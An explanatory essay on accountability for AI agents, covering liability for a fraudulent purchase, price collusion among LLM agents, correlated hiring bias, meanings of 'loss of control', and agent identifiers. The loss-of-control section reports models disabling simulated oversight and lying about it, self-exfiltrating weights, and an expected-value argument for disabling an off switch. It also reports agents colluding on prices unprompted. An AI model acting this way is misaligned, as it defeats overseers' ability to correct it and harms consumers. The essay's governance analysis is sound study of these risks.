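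The link between autonomy and prediction is doubtful too. An outcome can be easy to predict even if the acts that lead to it are not. If a loss is 90 per cent likely whatever the agents do, everyone can predict it fairly well, however independent the agents are. One formula in the paper's appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome, but that term is missing from the final limit of 1 − Λ.

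The other premises also fit real institutions poorly. Every participant in the model is either a human or a program, but the party that pays compensation is usually a company. Employers can be liable for what their employees do at work even if they did not predict it. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a loss it cannot divide, so the victim's compensation does not depend on shares that add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite this doctrine as a precedent for the shared accountability they recommend above the threshold.

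None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three worked examples crosses the threshold. A clinical system has a Λ of 0.175 and a group of trading agents has 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667, and a system that assists elected officials has no feedback loop. They had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to produce an impossible case. They also generated 3,000 artificial groups, which behaved as the formula predicts, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem is therefore an objection to one way of dividing blame, which existing institutions mostly do not use.

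### Who answers for the frying pans

Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy from research on public services. The responsible party can correct the error, pay compensation, accept a sanction or guarantee that the failure will not happen again. In the purchasing example, different parties can provide different remedies. The table rests on some plausible assumptions about what each party knew.

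| Party | What it knew | What it could have prevented | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | That there were no pans | The whole fraud | The money and any misuse of the addresses, if anyone can find the seller |
| Deployer | That its agent could start sub-agents and pay unfamiliar sellers | The payment, by checking new sellers or pausing for approval | The agent's design, compensation and a change to the service |
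| Shop owner | That the agent could spend money and read the order file, but nothing about this order | Part of the harm, through tighter limits on spending and data | Refunds to customers and a warning about their data |
| Model developer | How the model behaved in tests, but nothing about the shop | Perhaps a general tendency to trust unverified sellers | Weaknesses that it knew about and concealed, or should have tested for |
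| Marketplace | The seller's account and sales history | The listing, if there were warning signs | Its checks on sellers and the removal of this one |
| Payment service | The amount, the payer and the recipient | The transfer, if it looked suspicious | Any fraud protection it had promised |

The seller is the most culpable party but may be impossible to find. If so, the dispute over the $2,400 will probably be between the shop and the deployer. A pause before the first payment to any new seller would have taken little effort, and the deployer could have built it once for all its customers. The owner chose to connect the payment account, but may not have known that a sub-agent could pick an unfamiliar seller. If the deployer had offered an approval setting and the owner had switched it off, the owner would bear more responsibility.

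The leaked addresses are a separate harm. The shop's regular suppliers also need addresses, and an employee might have sent the same file to one of them. The mistake was to treat an unchecked seller as a supplier. The customers can turn to the shop, the only party they know, and the shop can try to recover its costs from the deployer. This is fairer than expecting customers to find out what a sub-agent is.

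There is no responsibility gap in this case. Besides the seller, at least two parties could easily have taken precautions, which is much closer to the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes. A gap would be more plausible if there had been no fraud and everyone had taken reasonable care, but the agent had still caused a kind of loss nobody expected. Someone would then have to bear the loss even though nobody deserved blame for it.

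### Legal answers

Agency law governs the relation between principals and their human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies ideas from this law to AI. As Shapira and colleagues summarise his argument, Kolt found three main problems: an AI agent may have information that its principal lacks, it has discretion over open-ended tasks, and the mechanisms that keep human agents loyal do not work on it. The threat of dismissal might stop a human buyer from sending customers' addresses to an unchecked seller, but it does not deter software. Kolt also thinks conventional methods of control work poorly for decisions that are fast, numerous and hard to interpret, so he proposes identifiers, logs and live monitoring.

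Agency law may be more useful for deciding whether a purchase binds the shop. Suppose the seller had been honest and the pans merely ugly. The owner had authorised the agent to buy stock, and would find it hard to disown the order just because a person would have chosen differently. However, software is not a legal person, so a court can apply these rules to it only by analogy.

Legal scholars cited by Shapira and colleagues favour two other doctrines, partly because these would give companies a financial reason to design safer products. Under product liability, a developer can be liable for harm caused by a defective design. The shop could argue that an agent which pays unknown sellers without any check is defective. Under unjust enrichment, a court can make a company give up profits that it earned unjustly at other people's expense. Unjust enrichment would help the shop less, because the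 deployer earned only a subscription fee and the fraudster kept the $2,400.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If the shop sued in California, the deployer could not escape liability by saying that the sub-agent had chosen the seller on its own, but could still argue that the owner had given the agent too much access.

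AB 316 therefore prevents defendants from using the AI as a scapegoat, in Nissenbaum's sense, but it doesn't solve the problem of many hands. The shop would still have to prove its case against a particular defendant, and the deployer may hold most of the evidence.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure rules might not have helped the kitchenware shop, since a purchasing agent would probably not have counted as high-risk. For claims based on fault, victims in the EU still depend mainly on national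 law, and they often have to prove what happened inside a system that only the defendant can examine.

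## How do delayed and systemic harms build up?

The frying pan order had a date, a price and 40 customers the shop could name, but some harms have no single event to investigate. In 2023, Chan and colleagues called a harm systemic if it pervades society and delayed if it appears some time after its cause. In 2024, Chan and colleagues added diffuse harms, which are hard to see in any one case and become visible mainly when someone adds up many cases. Small losses may accumulate, a system may gradually change the people it serves, or many organisations may rely on models that make the same mistakes.

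### Small losses and high prices

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent slightly favours a marketplace owned by its deployer, and so pays 1 per cent too much. On a $2,400 order the loss is $24, which the owner would probably never notice, but over 10,000 such orders it comes to $240,000. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large platforms favour their own products.

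The 2023 paper gives the example of rent, citing evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A tenant who sees one rent increase cannot tell whether software or a housing shortage caused it.

Language-model agents can also keep prices high without being instructed to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulated two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each firm had its own agent, which set the firm's price each round after reading both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

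GPT-4 agents set prices well above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price in a single round. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern in February 2026, when they repeated the experiment 21 times with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 22 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47. If one owner had controlled both firms, the price would have been 1.92.

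The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, and some mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may have affected prices, but notes in favour of undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. When asked beforehand, GPT-4 said that it would not help with collusion. Two merchants using such agents could therefore act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

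*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents acting as firms chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves.

High prices are much harder to sustain when the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature at a time with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent was told to maximise profit over a long period, and a short-sighted one was not.

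| Sellers in the simulation | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
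| Five patient agents | 3% |

Real competitors usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the results for identical pairs probably exaggerate the danger in most markets. The risk may be higher in a town with only two or three sellers. Using different models is not enough to remove the danger, because the larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that prices also depend on how firms set up their agents. In their simulation, two firms sold identical goods and customers bought from whichever charged less. Agents that read the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents received only summaries of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 rounds. When these agents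 competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

### Recommenders that change their users

A simple recommender predicts what a user will click on next. One trained by reinforcement learning may instead maximise the time the user spends on the platform over several months. It can increase that time by changing what the user wants, as well as by predicting it.

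Imagine a video site that can show a viewer either cookery programmes or angry political clips. The viewer always watches 30 minutes of cookery a day. The viewer watches the clips for only 20 minutes a day at first, but after two weeks likes them more and watches for 50. A system that maximises today's viewing will show cookery. Over 60 days, however, cookery produces 1,800 minutes of viewing and the clips produce 2,580. A system that maximises the 60-day total will favour the clips, although nobody told it to change anyone's interests.

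The harm is hard to detect because the system's own measure of success improves. A survey after two months might not help either, because the respondent's tastes would already have changed, and they might sincerely say that the recommendations were excellent.

Chan and colleagues (2023) cite several studies showing that long-horizon recommenders have an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs. This incentive doesn't establish that YouTube or Facebook has changed anyone in this way. They also report that the evidence on whether social media causes polarisation or poor mental health is often mixed. Many of the alleged harms also involve algorithms that nobody trained to plan over long periods. A convincing test would randomly assign users to short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders and follow them for months, which hardly anyone except the platforms could do.

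### Many employers and similar models

In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent whose ongoing task is to find and hire the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and analyses how well the new employees perform. Any bias could become entrenched, partly because the agent never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The bias's worst effects might be visible only across many companies.

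A person rejected because of one employer's bias can try another employer, but this helps less if the employers' models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

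Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 firms that ranked real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20 per cent. Some increase over random ranking is expected because unsuitable applicants ought to be rejected by every firm, so the simulation alone cannot separate unfair exclusion from agreement about who is qualified.

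*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) partly separates them. The study covered 76 occupations and ten open models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two invented applicants, and the model chose one for an interview. They changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, but kept the qualifications the same. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

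The further training raised systemic exclusion from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more often for reasons other than demographic bias, probably because the trained models paid more attention to qualifications. But exclusion also became more unequal, affecting 20.1 per cent of the older applicants and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. Eight of the ten models had shifted against older applicants during training. The models were fairly small and the applicants were short, artificial profiles, so these percentages are not estimates for real job seekers.

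Exclusion does not necessarily reduce the number of people hired. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that applicants may benefit on average when firms use the same algorithm, since those with several offers can choose between them. The harm falls on the people whom every firm rejects.

### A gap that no employer can see

Suppose that a hiring agent selects 10 per cent of applicants from one group and 8 per cent from another, and that the two groups are equally qualified. An employer with 60 applicants from each group would expect the agent to select 6 people from the first and 4.8 from the second. Chance alone often produces a larger difference. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance variation, is

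√(0.10 × 0.90/60 + 0.08 × 0.92/60) ≈ 0.052

The gap of 0.02 is about 0.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want a gap of about 2 standard errors before they take it seriously, so this employer could keep perfect records and still miss the gap.

Suppose that 200 such employers use the same agent and pool their results. There are now 12,000 applicants in each group, and the standard error shrinks by a factor of √200, or about 14, to 0.0037. The same gap is now about 5.4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it amounts to 240 fewer people selected from the second group. Reaching 2 standard errors would take pooled results from about 28 employers, or about 28 years of results from a single employer with one such hiring round a year.

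The calculation assumes that the employers have different applicants. If the same 120 people applied to all 200 employers and the agent always made the same decision about each person, pooling would add no information. Analysts therefore need to know when two applications come from the same person. They should also compare people who applied for the same job, since the groups might otherwise appear to differ only because they sought different kinds of work.

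Only someone who keeps records from many employers for long enough can detect the gap. The deployer is the obvious candidate if it serves all 200, but it may not know which group each applicant belongs to, and it has little commercial reason to look for evidence against its own product. If the employers use several deployers whose agents run on the same model, each deployer may have too few cases. Bone and colleagues conclude that individual firms can hardly identify the problem, and that central regulators should measure how strongly different firms' biases are correlated. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when agents interact across organisations, some failures arise between the agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

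### Evidence from real markets

The evidence of harm from language-model pricing still comes from simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but adoption alone does not show whether their customers pay more. According to Keppo and colleagues, such systems are too new to have produced large-scale public data.

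The evidence about older pricing software is better. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the simulations in which a mixture of sellers kept prices down. Fish and colleagues mention another study, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence that the software was responsible, because the adopters may have differed from other firms in other ways. The US Department of Justice has also brought a case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. Keppo and colleagues say the case targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Such sharing can raise rents without any agent planning it.

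Bone and colleagues compare their results with a large hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022), who sent fictitious applications to American firms. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names, almost exactly the gap in the calculation above. But discrimination varied greatly between firms, so an applicant could escape the worst of it by applying elsewhere. Bone and colleagues predict that widespread use of similar models could remove this variation. Their experiment makes the prediction plausible, but they did not observe real employers before and after they adopted the models.

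Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms entered a destabilising feedback loop. The harm was systemic but almost immediate, which is one reason people noticed it.

### Whether agency is the cause

Agency arguably only enlarges harms that automated decisions already cause. The 2023 paper acknowledges that ordinary automated decisions can have similar diffuse and long-term effects. The hiring experiments did not involve agents in any strong sense, since the models only rated or compared applicants when asked. The models' errors would overlap just as much if a recruiter triggered every decision. Greater agency makes the harm worse mainly by letting an agent make the final decision in place of recruiters, who would overrule the same model's ranking in different ways.

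The case for agency as a cause is strongest where long-term planning alone changes the result. Keppo and colleagues came close to testing this. Two patient agents set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two short-sighted agents set roughly competitive prices. The recommender example is similar because the angry clips become worthwhile only over a long period. In the market Bichler and colleagues studied, older learning algorithms mostly competed. When they excluded the UCB algorithm, 20 of the remaining 21 pairings ended near the competitive price.

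Other results fit this view less well. Fish and colleagues told some agents that profit now was always better than profit later, and the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. This instruction may have been too mild to make the agents short-sighted, and the researchers speculate that any mention of the future made the agents give the future more weight. Simple trial-and-error programs have also learned to keep prices high in some earlier simulations. Chan and colleagues note that even a basic predictive algorithm can shift users' interests if its training happens to reward this.

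Agency is probably a cause of harm when a system optimises over a long period, but correlated rejection, where many systems reject the same person, seems to come mostly from similarities between the models. A rule that covered only highly agentic systems would miss a program that scores CVs one at a time, even if thousands of employers used it.

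## What does "loss of human control" mean, and to whom?

In principle, someone can still switch off the hiring and pricing systems described so far. "Loss of human control" usually refers to situations where switching a system off is no longer possible or would no longer help, but writers disagree about which situations count. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report on technical AI governance, found no common definition that people could widely act on, in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. Accountability researchers mostly worry that a community can no longer decide how it is governed, while researchers who study catastrophic risk mostly worry about AI systems that nobody can stop or correct.

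### Collective disempowerment

Chan and colleagues (2023) start from collective self-governance, a community's capacity to decide how to govern itself. The community can be a neighbourhood, a state or all of humanity. They call the loss of this capacity collective disempowerment and describe two forms of it.

In one form of loss of control, power passes from all humans to AI systems. A society might deliberately hand over a function, such as deciding tax policy. It might also lose control gradually, as separate groups each delegate something that seems worthwhile to them and poses too little risk to the community for them to worry about. Regaining control could then be hard. It is difficult to specify the right goal for a system, and even a system trained on the right goal may behave differently in new conditions. People may also fail to understand what the system is doing, since an explanation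 of one decision does not explain a plan made up of thousands of decisions.

In the other form, power becomes concentrated in what Burrell and Fourcade (2021) call the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who often move between these roles. Chan and colleagues give two reasons why agency would increase this group's power. First, large companies produce most of the large-scale results in machine learning, and scale is one of the main ways to make systems more agentic. Second, more agentic systems could take over work that software has not been able to do, such as running a business or deciding a country's economic policy.

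"Loss of human control" describes only the first form well, because in the second a few people gain control while everyone else loses it. The evidence for the second form is stronger, but it mainly concerns who builds large models rather than who governs with them. For the first form, Chan and colleagues describe mechanisms and incentives but give no example of a community that has already lost control in this way.

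### Power that nobody can explain

Chan and colleagues argue that self-governance also requires people to understand why decisions are made. For this they rely on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. He thinks such power needs justification in three respects: what it is for, how the powerful use it, and whether they have a right to it. For example, a wise ruler whom nobody chose might use power for good ends and still have no right to it.

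When the stakes are high and the powerful govern others, Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power are using their power legitimately and have the authority to use it. He gives two main arguments. First, people cannot hold the powerful to a rule if they cannot tell whether anyone has broken it. Second, a community authorizes its rulers in much the same way as a person consents, and consent has doubtful force when the person does not know what they are consenting to.

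Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot check the constable's authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed. An AI agent that rejected a claim in a ministry's name would be in a similar position if nobody could verify that it was the ministry's agent.

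The requirement is only that the powerful be able to explain any decision if asked, and an explanation of the whole decision system may be enough. A public authority could therefore arguably meet the requirement with a model whose inner workings are obscure, if the authority could show which rules the system follows, what evidence it used and how people can challenge the result. This is harder with an agent that plans over a year, because officials may know its goal and rules without knowing why it chose a particular series of steps.

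### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, but they did not agree on what that control involves. The concept is still vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make it precise. They argue that a human "in the loop" is not enough, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no information and no real choice. They propose two necessary conditions:

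- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

A system can give correct answers and still fail the tracking condition. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts or people's reasons were different, so a record of good results does not prove that a system meets the condition.

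The tracing condition is similar to the reason for blaming a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but was responsible for the earlier decision to drink. For machines, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the person at the end of the trace must also understand what the system can do and be in a position to take responsibility for it. Traceability alone therefore doesn't satisfy the condition. For example, a log might lead from the frying pan order to the shop's owner, who had no idea that a sub-agent could pay a stranger.

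The same 2026 paper argues that an agent can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and fail to track their more distant ones. For example, the shop's agent found cheap pans, as the owner had asked, but the owner wanted a low price only in order to have pans to sell.

The definition of meaningful human control does not settle whose reasons a system should track, a limit that matters for collective disempowerment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under such control can still pursue bad goals. If only the deployer's reasons counted, an agent that served its deployer at the public's expense could meet both conditions. The conditions are also hard to apply in practice. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them.

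### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, propose a simpler limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They divide systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything |
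| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer has written | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the details of the request | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, at different levels of autonomy. More autonomy can bring benefits, especially more help for the user, but it also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy and recommended systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems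 and discovered the error.

Their conclusion rests on a review of product descriptions and earlier research, so it is a reasoned judgement about risk rather than a measurement. The levels also describe how a program works, while the harm depends largely on what the program can access. A multi-step agent with access to a bank account could empty it, whereas an agent that writes code on an isolated computer may be unable to affect anything outside that computer.

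It is also unclear how much they want to rule out. Their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level, but elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under the table's definition, developers would have to give up ordinary coding agents, even those confined to a test environment. The second definition is easier to defend, but it depends on whether the constraints hold.

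### Systems that nobody can stop

Researchers who study catastrophic risk usually use "loss of control" to mean that the system itself escapes control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two influential definitions. In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of research on general-purpose AI, loss of control means that one or more systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

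The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three conditions for severe loss of control. A system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The tendency may come from someone's instructions, but the more common concern is misalignment, in which a system tends to behave in ways its developers or users did not intend.

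A program might resist correction even if nobody asked it to. The usual argument for this relies on what Chan and colleagues call convergent instrumental goals, such as getting money or continuing to operate, which are useful for achieving many different final goals. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 8 points. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 9. A system that maximised its expected score would disable the switch, although its designers never gave it the goal of staying on.

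A penalty of more than 1 point for tampering would remove this advantage, but only if someone reliably detected the tampering. The argument also holds only if the system pursues its score consistently and can work out what the switch does. It shows why resistance could arise, but it is not evidence that today's language models have such a goal.

Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in laboratories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In another test, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. But the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught, and an instruction to succeed at all costs makes such behaviour more likely. The report also found that agents could not yet work on their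 own for as long as these scenarios require. That finding may be out of date, because the report appeared in February 2026, before METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and the incidents of that summer.

### Gradual disempowerment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these cases active loss of control and distinguishes them in a footnote from passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that they lose control without any system working against them. Passive loss of control is much closer to the accountability researchers' concern.

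*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) connects the two fields most directly. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders, which they may refuse to do. If AI systems replaced most of these people, voting might continue, but the government would have less reason to serve voters.

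This could happen even if every system followed its instructions exactly. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation in states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. People might even become richer while losing influence. Attempts to repair one institution could also weaken another. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with public payments, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

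Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and might lead to human extinction. They support the individual steps with historical examples, but the whole sequence is speculative. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. The argument also requires AI to replace people in nearly all important work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while states still needed many human workers, citizens would keep some of their influence.

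Gradual disempowerment would be very hard to trace. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional process that involves many systems and has no single defining event. An investigator could read every agent's complete log and find no agent that had done anything wrong.

### Where the meanings meet and conflict

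| | Collective disempowerment | Active loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | A community, to AI systems or to the few who run them | Everyone, including the developer | People in general |
| Over what? | How the community is governed | One or more AI systems | The economy, culture and the state |
| Does the system need aims of its own? | No | Usually, unless someone directs it to undermine control | No |
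| How fast? | Often gradually, but a community can hand over a function at once | Fast or slowly, depending on the scenario | Gradually |
| What counts as evidence? | Who makes decisions, and whether others can understand and reverse them | Deception, evasion of oversight or resistance to shutdown | AI's share of income and major decisions, and laws too complex for people to understand |
| What remedy follows? | Limits on delegation, approval before release, democratic oversight | Better training, monitoring and restricted permissions | Required human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic institutions |

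Chan and colleagues discussed reward hacking and instrumental goals in 2023, under the heading of harms yet to be identified. They cited an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. They warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

The two fields draw different lessons from reward hacking. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will deploy systems they know are dangerous because other people will be harmed instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more emphasis on the risk that a model could exploit flaws in safety tests, so that nobody discovers a dangerous capability until the model is in use. Both concerns are reasonable, and both are reasons for someone other than the developer to examine the system.

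The sharpest conflict is about the coding elite. If a company's agents always obey the company, there is no active loss of control, however much power the company has over everyone else. Some remedies for active loss of control could even increase that power. A developer that can monitor and stop every copy of its agent is better prepared for a dangerous malfunction, but it also gains information about its customers and power over them. Independent oversight of that power would reduce the conflict but probably not remove it.

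A third position is that ordinary precautions will be enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for an extreme loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also notes that costs and organisational obstacles can slow the spread of AI even when its capabilities improve quickly, which would give institutions time to adapt. These arguments address active loss of control better than dependence, which can grow even when monitoring shows that the agents are working normally. Adoption can also be fast. The share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025, although many may have used only a chatbot.

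### A benefits agency that depends on its agents

Suppose a public agency receives 40,000 benefit claims a month. It once had 200 caseworkers, who each handled 200 claims a month. AI agents now check the documents, decide the claims and order the payments, and only 30 caseworkers remain. The agents follow every instruction, and the off switch works.

In practice, the agency can no longer run the service without its agents. If it used the switch, the 30 caseworkers could handle 6,000 claims, or 15 per cent of the total. The other claimants would have to wait, and the backlog would grow by 34,000 every month.

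A test for active loss of control would check whether the agents stop on command, hide actions from monitors, obtain permissions that nobody gave them or behave differently during tests. These agents would pass, but the EU definition is less clear about such a case. The agency has arguably lost the ability to shut the agents down, but every source of risk the Code lists concerns the behaviour of models, not the dismissal of caseworkers.

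An investigator assessing collective disempowerment would start with the agency and the people it serves. The most direct measure is how many claims the staff could handle without the agents and how long it would take to train replacements. The investigator would also ask whether officials can explain the rules in use, whether claimants can appeal to a person with the power to change a decision, and whether the agency or its supplier decides when the agents change.

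The remaining caseworkers need testing too, because they may have lost some of their skill or come to trust the agents too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after three months of AI support. In another experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The agency could insert claims with known errors and count how many its caseworkers catch.

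The two tests can also give the opposite results. In a small trial with 50 claims, an agent might try to disable its monitor while the agency still had all 200 caseworkers. This would be a warning of active loss of control, but the agency could end the trial the same day and lose very little. The same behaviour would be far more dangerous in the agency with 30 caseworkers, where officials might leave a faulty agent running because stopping it would leave 34,000 people without a decision. If staff regularly processed a sample of claims without the agents, the agency would know how long it could keep them switched off.

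## How would an agent identifier work?

An agent identifier is a mark or credential attached to an agent's outputs or requests. It would show that an agent is acting and which one it is, which people need to know before they can stop the agent or question the people behind it. The marketplace that took the order for frying pans had no reliable way to find this out.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, leaves three decisions to the designer, including which outputs carry the identifier. A request to an online service can include it in a header, a line of data sent ahead of the content, but an image would need a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. Designers could also limit identifiers to important outputs, such as purchases.

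Another decision is who can see the identifier. In a payment, this could be the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's interface, or any combination of them. Other agents may need to see it too, because some problems arise only when several agents interact.

The designer also has to decide how specific the identifier is. A general mark showing only that an agent is involved would be enough to comply with a law that requires bots to disclose themselves, or to count how often agents use a service. With such a mark, the marketplace would have known that software placed the order, but not whose software it was. Anyone who wants to report or stop a particular agent needs a unique identifier.

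### What the identifier refers to

A unique identifier can be a meaningless string of characters, like a number plate, as long as somebody can look up what it refers to. Chan and colleagues call the linked information an agent card and divide it into three groups:

- The underlying system: test results, previous incidents, and the models and other components it depends on.
- The particular agent: its goal, tools and permissions, who or what started it, how long it will run, and how easily a person can oversee it.
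- The parties behind it: the user, the developers, the compute provider and any people the agent has dealt with.

Some entries are much easier to fill in than others. The deployer of the purchasing agent could copy the list of tools from its own settings. But the card could also include the goal the system appears to be pursuing and the number of people it can directly affect, which require judgement.

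The name is easy to confuse with the "Agent Card" in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google published in April 2025. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes that card as a file listing what an agent can do and how other software must authenticate itself. Other agents use it to decide whether to pass on a task, so it is more like an advertisement than a safety record.

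Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argue that an ID should belong to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same system can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Their proposed identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history.

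Existing identifiers are not enough to recognize the same agent across services. An API token, the credential a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a customer, and only to that service. An IP address can change, and several people may share one. A marketplace and a payment service could therefore both keep perfect records and still be unable to tell that they had dealt with the same agent.

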